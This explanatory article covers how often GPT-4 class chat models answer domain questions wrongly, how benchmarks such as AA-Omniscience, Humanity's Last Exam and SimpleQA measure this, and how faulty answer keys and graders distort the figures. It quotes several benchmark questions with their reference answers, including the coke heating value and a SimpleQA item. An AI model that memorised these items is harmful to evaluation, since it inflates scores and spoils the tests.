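# Factual errors in GPT-4 class chat models: how often domain questions are answered wrongly, and why a correct answer is hard to confirm

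## What counts as a factual error in a chat model's answer

A chat model is a computer program that answers typed questions in ordinary prose. The best known is ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in late 2022. GPT-4, a much stronger model, followed in March 2023. People now ask such programs about drug doses, appeal deadlines, tax rules and the strength of materials. These are *domain questions*, which normally take specialist knowledge to answer well. Most get a fluent, orderly reply, but some of the replies are false and usually read just like true ones.

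A model can do well on professional exams and still make factual errors. In OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), GPT-4 placed in the top tenth of test takers on a simulated bar exam, while its predecessor, GPT-3.5, placed in the bottom tenth. GPT-4 scored 75% on a self-assessment test of medical knowledge. OpenAI cautioned in the same report that the model was "not fully reliable" and could be confidently wrong.

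People who rely on these answers may want to know how often the model is wrong, or whether a particular answer is wrong. To answer either question, it helps to know where the answers come from and what counts as wrong.

### How a chat model produces an answer

Developers build a chat model in two stages. They start with a neural network, in effect a very large set of adjustable numbers, and train it on a huge body of text to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word). At each point in the text, the network outputs a probability for every possible next token, and training adjusts the numbers to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The result is the *base model*, which can extend a document from its opening. Software picks one of the probable tokens, adds it to the text, feeds the longer text back in and repeats. Because the pick usually involves some chance,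 the same question can get different answers.

*Post-training* then turns the model from one that continues documents into an assistant. OpenAI used reinforcement learning from human feedback for its GPT models, which the *GPT-4 System Card* (2023) describes as further training towards outputs that human labellers prefer. GPT-4's ability to answer exam questions seems to come mostly from before this stage. OpenAI found that the base model and the post-trained model did equally well on average on multiple-choice exams. Post-training considerably improved results on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model can tell facts from appealing misconceptions, but it also made the model's confidence a less reliable guide to whether its answers were correct.

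Neither stage trains the model to look things up. The training text changes the network's numbers, but the network contains no table of heating values or register of court cases to consult. Most of GPT-4's training text dated from before September 2021, so the model generally lacked knowledge of later events. It also did not learn from experience, so a mistake that one user corrected could recur for the next.

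An answer that draws only on training is *closed-book*. Many products now add *retrieval*, in which software fetches documents from the web or a database and gives them to the model with the question. This improves accuracy, but the model still composes its answer token by token, and the documents may be unreliable. In *New sources of inaccuracy?*, Shao (2025) reports that in February 2025 Google's AI Overview, a summary that appears above search results, cited as fact an April Fool's story about microscopic bees powering computers.

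The phrase *GPT-4 class* covers GPT-4 and chat models of roughly equal ability. It includes GPT-4o, released in 2024, which matched GPT-4 Turbo, an updated GPT-4, on English text and code, according to OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024). It excludes GPT-3.5, which is less capable. The leading models of late 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 family, are well above this class. In *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked Fable first and Astra second for overall ability, ahead of Gemini 4 Carbon. Findings about the GPT-4 class do not automatically apply to these newer models, which could be more or less accurate.

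### Ways for an answer to go wrong

A chat model's false statements are usually called *hallucinations*. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) defines hallucinations as plausible falsehoods and treats them as a special case of a wider class of errors. A misspelt word is also an error, but readers wouldn't mistake it for a fact. Hallucinations are troublesome because they sound as if they could be true and the model presents them as true.

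Some hallucinations are *fabrications*, which invent a thing such as a court case, a journal article or an animal. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example "The Parisian Tiger was hunted to extinction in 1885", about a creature that never existed. An *ordinary error* gets a detail wrong about something real, such as the year of a genuine judgment. A search will often expose a fabrication because it finds nothing, but it will find the genuine judgment, and a hurried reader may take that as confirmation of the wrong year.

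Some errors can be classed either as misdescribing a real document or as inventing one. Kalai and colleagues asked three chat models, without web search, for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation. GPT-4o answered "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning" and dated it 2002. DeepSeek and Llama each gave a different title, dated 2005 and 2007 respectively. Kalai did write a dissertation, in 2001, so in one sense the models misdescribed a real document. But he never wrote one with any of those titles, so the models could also be said to have invented one. Each title suits a computer scientist with Kalai's interests, so the wording doesn't reveal the error.

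An answer can also mislead by *omission*, when it leaves out something the question called for, even if every sentence in it is true. Omission is more likely in long answers than in short ones, and it often occurs alongside outright errors. *Black Box Warning* (2023), a commentary on language models in infectious-disease medicine, describes a treatment plan that GPT-3.5 wrote for a patient with HIV and cryptococcal meningitis, a fungal infection around the brain. The plan included starting antiretroviral drugs immediately, although a randomised trial had shown that early treatment increases deaths in such patients. It also proposed medical treatment for raised pressure in the skull, where clinical guidelines recommend removing cerebrospinal fluid. The commentary notes that the plan may look sound to a nonspecialist.

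Finally, a model may give an *abstention* instead of an answer, such as "I don't know" or a request for more context. An abstention contains no false statement about the subject, but it does not help the person who asked. Whether a test counts abstentions as failures or as sensible responses strongly affects which models score well.

### Contradicting the user's text and contradicting the world

All of these cases compare an answer with facts about the world, but an answer can also conflict with text the user supplied. If a user pastes in an article that says the US drug regulator approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019, and the model's summary states that the regulator rejected it, the summary is wrong regardless of what happened in 2019. Researchers call this an *intrinsic* hallucination. Statements that conflict with outside facts, or that the supplied material doesn't support, are *extrinsic*,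 though definitions of the exact boundary vary.

An answer can be true but unfaithful to the text it is meant to draw on. *The Map of Misbelief* (2025) gives the hypothetical example of a text which states that Google was founded in 2001, and a model that answers 1998. The model's answer is correct, but it would count as a failure in a test of summarising, though not to someone who only wanted to know the company's age.

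OpenAI made a similar distinction when it tested GPT-4. In a *closed-domain* hallucination, the model is told to use only a given text but adds material from elsewhere. In an *open-domain* hallucination, it makes a false claim about the world without reference to any text. In OpenAI's internal tests, GPT-4 beat GPT-3.5 by 29 percentage points at avoiding closed-domain hallucinations and by 19 points at avoiding open-domain ones. The exact figures deserve some caution because OpenAI was testing its own models, but the difference between the two improvements suggests that progress on one problem is a poor guide to progress on the other.

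Some factual errors are easier to check than others. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and in ten trials it answered 2 or 3, which anyone can see is wrong by looking at the word. Checking a claim about the world requires an authority outside the conversation. Domain questions are mostly about the world, so these are the errors that matter for them. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) follows earlier work by Augenstein and colleagues in using "hallucination" for conflicts with the evidence a model was supposed to use, and "factuality" for truth about the world. It also points out that a comparison across benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) is partly a comparison of definitions. A low "hallucination rate" on a summarising test is therefore weak evidence of how well a model will answer closed-book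 questions in law or engineering.

### The quarrel over the word

Many writers, prominently physicians, dislike the term "hallucination". In psychiatry, a hallucination is a sensory experience with no outside stimulus, and a language model has no senses. Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023), in *Hallucination or Confabulation?*, recommend *confabulation*, the psychiatric term for a false memory produced without intent to deceive, though they concede that fewer people understand it. OpenAI also acknowledged in 2023 that "hallucination" may suggest a human-like mind and give people a wrong picture of how the model learns. In *Borrowing Carefully*, a letter to the medical journal *NEJM AI*, Vannacci (2026) objected that the word puts the fault in perception.

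The objection is fair, but the proposed replacement, "confabulation", is also a problem because its advocates define it differently. de Boer, Ciampelli and colleagues (2026), in *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?*, apply it to plausible inventions that fill a gap. They exclude mistakes that a model repeats from its training text, because such a model is merely misinformed. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024) narrows the term further, to claims that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that they change with irrelevant details such as the random numbers used to choose tokens. In its example, a model asked for the target of the drug sotorasib sometimes answers "KRAS G12C", which is correct, and sometimes "KRAS G12D", which is wrong, even though the instructions are identical.

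These distinctions are more useful to someone studying the causes of errors than to someone who has to act on the answer, since a wrong drug target does the same damage whether the model learned it from a bad web page or produced it by chance. The common word "hallucination" covers both cases and is adequate as long as it isn't taken as a claim about perception.

### One question and four answers

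One question from *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) shows how the terms apply. Artificial Analysis built this set of 6,000 questions on 42 topics in law, health, engineering and other fields. The example question asks for the higher heating value of coal coke made from bituminous coal, in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. Coke is the carbon-rich fuel that remains after coal is baked without air. Its higher heating value is the heat it gives off when it burns completely, including the heat released as any steam condenses. A Btu is roughly the heat needed to warm a pound of water by one degree Fahrenheit, and a short ton is 2,000 pounds.

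The test is closed-book. The models get no documents or tools, and their instructions tell them to answer only if confident, because no answer is better than a wrong one. A separate model then compares each response with the *answer key*, the list of reference answers. Jackson and colleagues illustrate the four possible grades like this:

| Response | Grade |
|---|---|
| "24.8" | Correct |
| "25" | Partially correct: accurate, but not to one decimal place |
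| "28.0 million Btu per short ton" | Incorrect |
| "I'm not certain of the exact value…" | Not attempted (an abstention) |

The wrong answer is about 13% too high, enough to spoil a fuel calculation. It is an ordinary error rather than a fabrication, since coke exists and has a heating value. The grade for "25" depends on the precision required: the figure is good enough for a rough estimate, but the question required a decimal place.

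A reader who is not a fuel engineer cannot tell whether 24.8 or 28.0 is correct, because both are plausible numbers of the right size with one decimal place. The wrong answer may even look better because it includes units. General knowledge can also mislead. The correct figure, 24.8 million Btu per short ton, is about 28.8 megajoules per kilogram, so a reader who vaguely remembers a metric figure of 28-point-something for coke may find 28.0 reassuring. Of the four answers, the abstention is the only one a reader can classify without checking it.

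### A rate and a single answer

Artificial Analysis can mark the answer 28.0 wrong because it has the answer key. With a key and enough questions, measuring how often a model errs is mostly counting. Most of the effort goes into choosing questions that resemble the ones people will ask and getting the key right, though a few wrong entries in the key will change the total only slightly. The resulting error rate is useful to anyone who has to judge a model in general, such as a hospital choosing which system to buy.

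The engineer with one number on the screen, by contrast, has no answer key and can use an error rate only as a starting point. Suppose a model faces 100 questions about fuels, answers 50 correctly, gives false answers to 20 and abstains on the other 30. Its *error rate*, the share of all questions that get a false answer, is 20%. But the engineer did get an answer, so the relevant share is 20 out of the 70 questions answered, or 29%. That figure applies only if the coke question is typical of the 100. It may not be, because it asks for an exact number from a technical table, and a model that does well on fuels in general may do badly on exact numbers.

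A low error rate does not make a false answer easier to recognize. If only 2 answers in 100 were false, the engineer could be more confident in 24.8, but a false 28.0 would look no different from the 98 correct answers. Checking the figure in a reliable table would settle this one case, but it would provide almost no evidence of how often the model is wrong, because one correct answer is compatible with almost any error rate.

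## Measuring an error rate

To find out how often a model is wrong, a tester chooses questions, decides the right answer to each, gives the model the questions with some instructions, grades the replies, computes one or more rates, and estimates how far chance could have shifted the result. Each step involves choices, some of which can change the final figure by tens of percentage points. AA-Omniscience, the test that contains the coke question, is a good example because Jackson and colleagues published its prompts, grading rules and formulas.

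### Choosing the questions and fixing the key

The ideal test set is a random sample of the questions people really ask, but few testers have access to one, so most write their own. Jackson and colleagues started from six domains: business, health, law, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and a combined domain of science, engineering and mathematics. These domains accounted for 44% of US wages in 2024. The researchers split them into 42 topics and collected authoritative sources for each, using the latest version where they could.

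An automated agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5 turned the sources into 6,000 questions. It built each question around a fact in a source and took the answer from that same source. The agent then revised the questions so that each had a single short answer, which an expert could give without having read that source. "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" has many right answers, so the agent narrowed it to the Privy Council case decided in 2020. It threw out a question about when the Python 3.13 documentation was last changed, because the answer depends on one web page and is not a fact about the programming language itself.

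The agent also filtered for difficulty. Jackson and colleagues wanted questions that only an expert in the field could answer, and they tested the questions on models from many laboratories to make sure the final set was hard enough.

Automation makes a test of this size affordable, since people only have to review and validate the questions. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that because GPT-5 wrote, filtered and revised everything, the wording may favor GPT-5 and closely related models. All the questions are in English, and many of the sources come from the United States and Britain. The team published 600 of the questions and kept the rest private, because developers could otherwise train their models on the answers.

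### Setting the prompt and grading the replies

The prompt includes instructions to give just the answer, without explanation, and to abstain when unsure. Without the instruction to abstain, the same model would probably guess more often, and its error rate would rise with no change in its knowledge. An error rate therefore depends on both the model and the prompt. Most chat users add no such instruction, which is one reason to expect more guessing in ordinary use than in this test.

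Jackson and colleagues tested 36 models and got 216,000 replies, far too many for people to grade. They tried four models as graders and chose Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash because it agreed best with human graders.

### From grades to rates

Let *c* be the number of correct answers, *p* the number of partially correct ones, *i* the number of false ones and *a* the number of abstentions. Jackson and colleagues compute three measures:

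$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{c}{c+p+i+a}$$

$$\text{hallucination rate} = \frac{i}{p+i+a}$$

$$\text{net score} = 100 \cdot \frac{c-i}{c+p+i+a}$$

The net score, originally called the Omniscience Index, runs from −100 to 100. It adds a point for a correct answer, subtracts a point for a false one and ignores abstentions and partial answers. A model that gives as many false answers as correct ones scores zero.

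The error rate, *i* divided by the number of all questions, is missing from this list, but anyone can work it out from accuracy and the hallucination rate. In November 2025 GPT-5, set to a high level of reasoning effort, had an accuracy of 39% and a hallucination rate of 81%. It therefore failed to answer 61% of the questions correctly, and in 81% of those cases it gave a false answer. Since 0.81 × 61 is about 49, GPT-5 gave a false answer to about 49% of all the questions. Claude 4.5 Haiku, a small and cheap model from Anthropic, had an accuracy of 16% and a hallucination rate of 26%. It failed to answer 84% correctly, and 0.26 × 84 is about 22, so it gave a false answer to about 22% of the questions. (In their launch article Jackson and colleagues put Haiku's hallucination rate at 28% in one place and 26% in another. The higher figure would make its error rate about 24%.)

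The table adds two models, xAI's Grok 4 and Anthropic's Claude 4.1 Opus. Accuracy and hallucination rate are the published figures, and the other columns are calculated from them and rounded. The last column excludes partial answers and gives the share of the rest that were false.

| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Error rate | Net score | False share of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
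| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 81% | 49% | −10 | 56% |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 64% | 39% | 0 | 50% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 48% | 31% | 5 | 46% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 26% | 22% | −6 | 58% |

### How the ranking changes with the measure

GPT-5 and Grok 4 tie for the highest accuracy, and Haiku has by far the lowest. Haiku also has the lowest hallucination rate and error rate, while GPT-5 has the highest of both. Opus has the highest net score of all 36 models, and only GPT-5.1 and Grok 4 also scored above zero.

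The last column matters most to somebody who already has an answer on the screen, like the engineer with the coke figure, and Haiku loses its advantage there. It gave far fewer false answers than GPT-5, but mainly because it gave far fewer answers, and those it did give were false about as often. A model can have a low error rate because it knows a lot or because it abstains a lot, and readers can't tell which from the error rate alone.

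The hallucination rate can rise even when a model improves, because it is the share of false answers among only the questions the model didn't answer correctly. The model in the earlier example answered 50 of 100 fuel questions correctly, gave 20 false answers and abstained on 30, so its hallucination rate is 20 out of 50, or 40%. Suppose its developer then teaches it the answers to 25 of the questions on which it abstained. It now gives 75 correct answers and the same 20 false ones, and abstains on 5. Its hallucination rate has doubled to 20 out of 25, or 80%. Only about 21% of its answers (20 of 95) are false, so a reader who takes the hallucination rate to be the share of answers that are false will overestimate that share almost fourfold.

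A model can raise its accuracy by guessing instead of abstaining, because some guesses will be right. The net score corrects for this by subtracting a penalty for each false answer, but the size of the penalty is a matter of judgment. Jackson and colleagues set it equal to the credit for a correct answer. As they point out, a model that abstained on every question would then score zero and rank fourth out of 36. In practice, every model attempted at least 42% of the questions. They suggest that a later version could halve the penalty.

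For some users the penalty should be higher instead, because a false answer, such as a wrong drug dose, can do far more harm than a correct one does good. If the penalty for a false answer is more than about two and a quarter times the credit for a correct one, Haiku scores higher than Opus. But both models then score far below zero, so a user would do better to ask neither of them these questions without a way to check the answers.

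### How much of the result is chance

A test uses a sample of questions, and another sample would have given a somewhat different rate. If a fraction *p* of *n* randomly chosen questions gets a false answer, the usual 95% margin is about

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

Suppose a hospital asks a model 200 questions and finds 20 false answers. The observed error rate is 10%, and the formula gives a margin of about 4 percentage points, so the true rate could easily be anywhere from 6% to 14%. The hospital would need four times as many questions to halve the margin.

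The formula fails when there are no errors, because it then gives a margin of zero. It is better to calculate the probability of that result directly. If the true error rate were 3%, the chance of answering 100 questions without an error would be 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5%, so an error-free run of 100 questions is compatible with a true rate of almost 3%. As a rule of thumb, *n* questions without an error rule out rates above roughly 3/*n*. Showing that a model errs less than once in a thousand answers would therefore take about 3,000 questions without an error.

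AA-Omniscience does well by this standard because it has 6,000 questions. The margin is a little over one point on GPT-5's 49% and about two points on a net score, so luck very probably doesn't explain why Opus's score of 4.8 is above zero. But an average topic has only about 143 questions, which gives a margin of about 8 points for a model that is wrong half the time. The published sample of 600 questions has about 100 per domain, and Jackson and colleagues warn against using it to judge a model on any one domain.

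They ran the full test only once per model, because ten repeated runs on a sample of models had given almost identical net scores. Those repeated runs check the randomness in how a model picks its tokens, but not the effect of the choice of questions, which stayed the same in every run. The formula also doesn't allow for questions that resemble each other. If ten questions come from the same manual, a model that wasn't trained on it may miss all ten, so the real margin of error is wider than the calculated one.

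These margins are also accurate only if the answer key is right and the grader applied it properly. On hard tests, errors in the key and the grading can be larger than the sampling error.

### When the answer key is wrong

If 5% of the entries in an answer key are wrong, a model that answers every question correctly will score about 95%, because its answers to the other 5% won't match the key. A model could score higher only by making the same mistakes as the key, for instance because both drew on the same faulty web page.

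A few wrong entries in the answer key matter little when models are often wrong. If a model gets 40% of the questions right, a key with 5% wrong entries lowers its score to about 38%. Wrong entries matter much more when models are good. If one model is wrong on 1% of questions and another on 5%, the same key makes their error rates appear to be about 6% and 10%. The second model makes five times as many errors as the first, but its measured error rate is less than twice as high.

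The best-documented example is Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard academic questions that Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2026) describe in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*. Nearly 1,000 specialists contributed questions, and reviewers with graduate degrees screened them. The organisers expected these reviewers to check whether each question followed the guidelines, but not to check every solution in full.

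*About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, July 2025) describes an audit of the exam's 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions by FutureHouse, which develops AI tools for searching scientific literature. FutureHouse used one of those tools and independent experts. Peer-reviewed publications directly contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about 50%. The remaining 20% depended on interpretation. According to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, the original reviewers had spent only a few minutes on each question.

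In a later, larger audit, *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) at the Chinese company Alibaba checked all 2,500 questions. Outside experts judged each question, answer and worked solution separately, several AI models tried each question up to eight times, and internal reviewers made the final decision. Only 668 questions passed unchanged. The team repaired and certified another 1,143 and classed the remaining 689 as uncertain because it lacked the expertise or evidence to settle them.

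Many of the repairs were to the worked solution, which is not used in scoring, so they do not show that nearly three quarters of the keys were wrong. Of the 1,832 questions that did not pass the first stage, about half had valid answers. In this group, 37% of the mathematics answers and 38% of the biology and medicine answers were definitely wrong. In engineering and the humanities, the reviewers usually could not decide whether an answer was right or wrong.

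One of the wrong answers in the answer key concerned speculative decoding, which speeds up a language model by having a fast draft model propose tokens that the slower target model accepts or rejects. The question asked what share of the proposals the target should accept if both are the same model. The correct answer is exactly 1. The method accepts a token with a probability of 1 or the ratio of the two models' probabilities for it, whichever is smaller, and for identical models that ratio is 1. The key had "less than 1", on the grounds that chips round numbers slightly differently in the two roles, so a model that answered correctly would have been marked wrong.

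Zhai and colleagues then scored the same models on the old and repaired versions of the test. Scores on the whole test rose by 7 to 10 percentage points on average. GPT-5.2's score rose from 33% to 43% overall, and from 14% to 52% on the questions whose wording or answer the team had changed. The models also looked less overconfident, because some of the confident answers that had been marked wrong were right. On the changed questions, GPT-5.2's calibration error, which measures the gap between stated confidence and correctness, fell from 63 to 28 on a scale of 100.

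These gains may be a little too large. The auditors used disagreement between the models and the key as one sign that a question needed attention, so they were more likely to find errors whose correction would raise the models' scores than errors whose correction would lower them. Phan and colleagues give GPT-5's accuracy on the original test as 25.3%, plus or minus 1.7 points, which is about the sampling error expected with 2,500 questions. Repairing the key moved the scores of comparable models by several times that margin. But seven models finished in the same order on both versions, except that the repairs broke one tie. A faulty key can therefore still show which model is better while giving a poor estimate of how often either is wrong.

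### Why hard tests collect wrong keys

The selection process for Humanity's Last Exam helps explain the large number of errors in its answer key. The organisers accepted a question only if leading models failed it, and a model is marked wrong on any question with an incorrect key unless it happens to give the same incorrect answer.

For example, suppose specialists submit 1,000 questions, 50 of which have a wrong answer key, and the models know the right answer to 80% of them. The models correctly answer 760 of the 950 questions with a right key, and the organisers drop these, leaving 190. Nearly all of the 50 questions with a wrong key survive, because neither a correct answer nor most wrong answers would match the key. The final test then has about 240 questions, and the share with a wrong key has risen from 5% to about 21%.

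In the real case, contributors made more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions got past the models to human review. Review and later corrections, including a scheme that invited the public to report mistakes, removed some of the errors. AA-Omniscience also filters for difficulty, so wrong answer keys are probably somewhat concentrated there too. Artificial Analysis launched a revised version in October 2026, and its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists corrections to ambiguous or erroneous questions among the changes.

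### How often experts disagree

Calling an answer key "wrong" assumes that somebody knows the right answer, and experts often differ on hard questions. Phan and colleagues therefore prefer the term "disagreement rate". They recruited students from leading US universities to solve a sample of 200 questions in full. Where a student's result differed from the key, the students, the organisers and the question's author discussed it until they agreed. The organisers used the findings to remove or revise similar questions, then repeated the exercise with 200 new ones. The final estimate of the disagreement rate was 15.4%. With 200 questions, the sampling margin is about 5 points, so the true rate could be 10% or 20%. Phan and colleagues consider 15.4% in line with other well-known tests.

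Phan and colleagues reviewed the biology, chemistry and health questions separately after criticism of those subjects, and found about 18% of them faulty. That is well below FutureHouse's figure of about 30%, but the two reviews applied different rules. If Phan and colleagues had counted a question as faulty whenever a single reviewer objected, their figure would have been 25%. In several cases, only one reviewer knew of the evidence that confirmed the official answer, such as a decades-old paper.

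Some of the disputes are hard to resolve. Some questions rest on a contributor's own laboratory work, which others can't look up. The answers may be true, but they make a poor answer key because no one else can tell whether a model that contradicts them is wrong. Some multiple-choice questions ask only for the most plausible of the listed options, so reviewers who searched the literature for a definitive answer judged them by the wrong standard.

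An answer key therefore needs more than one expert per question. Ideally, the experts write their answers independently and without seeing the model's reply, since a fluent reply might sway them. The share of questions on which they disagree is worth publishing next to the error rate. If experts disagree on 18% of the questions, error rates of 6% for one model and 8% for another are weak evidence of which is more reliable.

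### Mistakes by the grader

Even with a perfect key, the grader has to decide whether a reply matches it, which can be difficult. The instructions that Jackson and colleagues gave their grading model run to several pages and are not entirely consistent. They require a number to be correct to the last significant figure of the key, but in one of their examples a height of 1.75 metres is accepted where the key has 1.73. In another, "100.2 million" is correct for a key of "100 million", while in a third, "28.1 million" is only partially correct for a key of 28 million.

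The same instructions class "1.5" as incorrect when the key is software version "1.5.0", although they describe the answer as "correct but incomplete", which sounds like the definition of a partial answer. They also count a reply as an abstention if the model says it doesn't know the answer but names two people it could be, one of whom is right. A human examiner might reasonably grade any of these cases differently.

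Humanity's Last Exam grades answers differently. Its grading model has to extract the final answer and compare it with the key, without trying to solve the problem itself. It may accept a number within a small margin of error, and it marks each answer as either correct or not correct. A reply of 25 to the coke question might pass under those rules, whereas AA-Omniscience grades it as partially correct. A difference in error rates between two tests therefore partly reflects their grading instructions.

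As with wrong keys, the effect of grading errors depends on how accurate the model is. Suppose a grader misjudges 2% of correct answers and 2% of wrong ones. A model that is wrong half the time will still appear to be wrong half the time, because the two kinds of mistake cancel out. A model that is wrong on 2% of questions will appear to be wrong on almost 4%, because the grader has many more correct answers to misjudge than wrong ones. As models improve, the grader's errors account for a larger share of the measured error rate.

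People can check the grading model by regrading a random sample of the replies and reporting how often they disagree with it. Jackson and colleagues compared candidate grading models with human graders before choosing one, but they don't report how often the chosen model still disagreed with the humans. Using several grading models can also help. For a separate test of legal work, Artificial Analysis averages the grades from three models made by different developers, in case a model is lenient towards its own family. It found little sign of such bias, but AA-Omniscience still relies on a single grader.

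### Facts that change

An answer key can go out of date. A tax threshold, a recommended dose or the holder of an office may change after the tester has fixed the key, and a correct answer from a model with more recent knowledge will then be marked wrong. Testers can prevent much of this by wording questions so that their answers don't change, for example by asking which version of a program introduced a feature or what a court decided in a 2020 case, rather than what the current threshold is.

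The opposite problem affects older models, which can't know about events after their training. Jackson and colleagues estimated when the answer to each question first became public, and deliberately favoured recent facts because professionals need them. They consider any resulting handicap fair and small, since fewer than 2% of the questions depend on facts that first became public in 2025. The handicap would be larger for GPT-4, whose training text mostly ended in September 2021. Some of its errors on such a test would be due to its age. Those errors matter to a user today but are weak evidence of how well it learned its training text.

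Tests also change between versions. The revised AA-Omniscience has 3,000 questions instead of 6,000 and a different grading model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. Artificial Analysis removed the questions that had become too easy to distinguish between models, along with the 600 it had published, and added new ones. Most models score lower on the new version, which Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* attributes to the change of questions rather than a decline in the models. So the 79% accuracy of Claude Fable 5.2, the leader on the new version in late 2026, is not directly comparable with GPT-5's 39% a year earlier.

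### Hard questions and everyday questions

Test builders choose difficult questions because a question that every model answers correctly can't help rank them. But a model's error rate on difficult questions is a bad estimate of how often it is wrong in daily use.

GPT-4o's 2.7% accuracy on Humanity's Last Exam is an extreme case. The organisers tested each question on GPT-4o and other models before accepting it. They accepted exact-answer questions only if every model failed them, and multiple-choice questions only if at most one model answered correctly. Phan and colleagues say the low scores are partly by design, and they attribute the few correct answers to randomness in how models respond. The 2.7% therefore doesn't show how reliable GPT-4o is on ordinary questions.

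AA-Omniscience applies a milder filter, but Jackson and colleagues likewise caution against applying its results to questions of a different difficulty. Suppose that 90% of the questions a firm's employees ask are routine, and that a model gets 2% of these wrong. Suppose the other 10% are as hard as those in AA-Omniscience, and that the model gets 49% of them wrong, as GPT-5 did on that benchmark. Its overall error rate is then 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 49% = 6.7%. The firm could not have predicted this from either rate alone, because the overall rate also depends on the mix of questions, which differs between a firm's tax department and its front desk.

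The rate for a particular workplace therefore has to be measured there. A hospital could draw 200 questions at random from those its staff have put to the model, keep the original wording, and have two clinicians independently write the answer key. If it found 13 false answers, the rate would be 6.5%, give or take about 3.5 percentage points. That is much less precise than the figure for GPT-5 on AA-Omniscience, but it measures the error rate on questions the hospital's staff ask. Examining the 13 errors individually would also be useful, because a misspelt brand name and a tenfold overdose each count as one error in the rate.

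## Closed-book error rates from GPT-4 to December 2026

Anyone without the time to run such a test has to start from published figures. Most of the closed-book figures below come from Artificial Analysis and OpenAI, which has reported some measure of factual error with many of its models since GPT-4. The two organizations use "hallucination rate" differently, and OpenAI's own usage varies, so figures with that label may measure different things.

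### GPT-4 at launch

When OpenAI launched GPT-4 in March 2023, it claimed that the model scored 19 percentage points higher than GPT-3.5 at avoiding open-domain hallucinations and 29 points higher at avoiding closed-domain ones. For the open-domain test, OpenAI collected real examples that had already been flagged as untrue, worked out a factual version where it could, and judged the models' output against that version.

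The difference between two scores doesn't reveal either score. A gain of 19 points would take GPT-4 to 59% if GPT-3.5 avoided hallucinations on 40% of the prompts, or to 99% if GPT-3.5 avoided them on 80%. OpenAI's claim is therefore consistent with GPT-4 failing on 41% of the prompts or on 1%. PC Gamer's *New ChatGPT bot is out, promises to hallucinate less* misreported the percentage points as percentages, calling GPT-4 "29% better" on closed domains and "only 19% better" on open ones. A 19% improvement on a score of 40% would be less than 8 points, not 19.

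OpenAI's technical report plots GPT-4's accuracy on nine internal tests, where an answer counted as accurate if it agreed with a human's ideal response. But OpenAI designed the questions to make models answer wrongly, so the scores don't measure how often GPT-4 was wrong on ordinary questions.

The closest figure to an absolute error rate in the GPT-4 technical report is the score on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 academic and professional subjects. GPT-4 chose the right option 86.4% of the time and GPT-3.5 70.0%, so GPT-4 was wrong on 13.6% of the questions. Multiple-choice scores overstate what a model knows, because a blind guess among four options is right a quarter of the time. If GPT-4 guessed blindly whenever it didn't know, it knew about 82% of the answers. Wrong options can also lead a model into error. One question on TruthfulQA asked for the surname of an American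 rock singer called Elvis who was the son of an actor. GPT-4 picked Presley, although the right answer, Perkins, was on the list.

### GPT-4o on SimpleQA

In late 2024, *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduced SimpleQA, an OpenAI test of 4,326 short questions. It is closer to ordinary chat use than a four-option test because the questions come without answer choices. Each question has a single answer that shouldn't change over time. For example, the answer to "Who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010?" is Michio Sugeno. The first three figures in each row below are the published results, and the last two are calculated from them.

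| Model (November 2024) | Accuracy | Error rate | Not attempted | Hallucination rate | False share of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.2% | 60.8% | 1.0% | 98% | 61% |
| GPT-4o mini | 8.6% | 90.5% | 0.9% | 99% | 91% |
| o1-preview | 42.7% | 48.1% | 9.2% | 84% | 53% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 28.9% | 36.1% | 35.0% | 51% | 56% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 23.5% | 36.9% | 39.6% | 48% | 61% |
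| Claude 3 Haiku | 5.1% | 19.6% | 75.3% | 21% | 79% |

GPT-4o gave a false answer to about three questions in five and abstained on one in a hundred. Anthropic's Claude models answered fewer questions correctly but abstained far more often, so their error rates were much lower. When Claude 3 Opus did answer, however, its answer was as likely to be false as one from GPT-4o.

The 61% is much too high as an estimate for everyday questions. The people who wrote the questions looked at four answers from OpenAI models, mostly versions of GPT-4, and kept a question only if at least one answer was wrong. This might have made the test unfairly hard for GPT-4o, but the Claude models, which were not used in the selection, were no more accurate. Only some of the questions are domain questions. Science and technology is the largest topic, with 858 questions, but others are about television shows and the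 dates on which albums went gold.

Wikipedia was among the sources for about 3,500 of the questions, so most of the facts GPT-4o got wrong were ones anyone could look up there. Wei and colleagues leave open whether a model that does well on short answers also does well on long answers containing many facts.

### The reasoning models of 2025

In the table, o1-preview is an early *reasoning model*. OpenAI trains such models with reinforcement learning to write out a long chain of thought before answering. In it, they can try different approaches and find mistakes. This helps a great deal in mathematics and programming, and one might expect it to reduce factual errors too.

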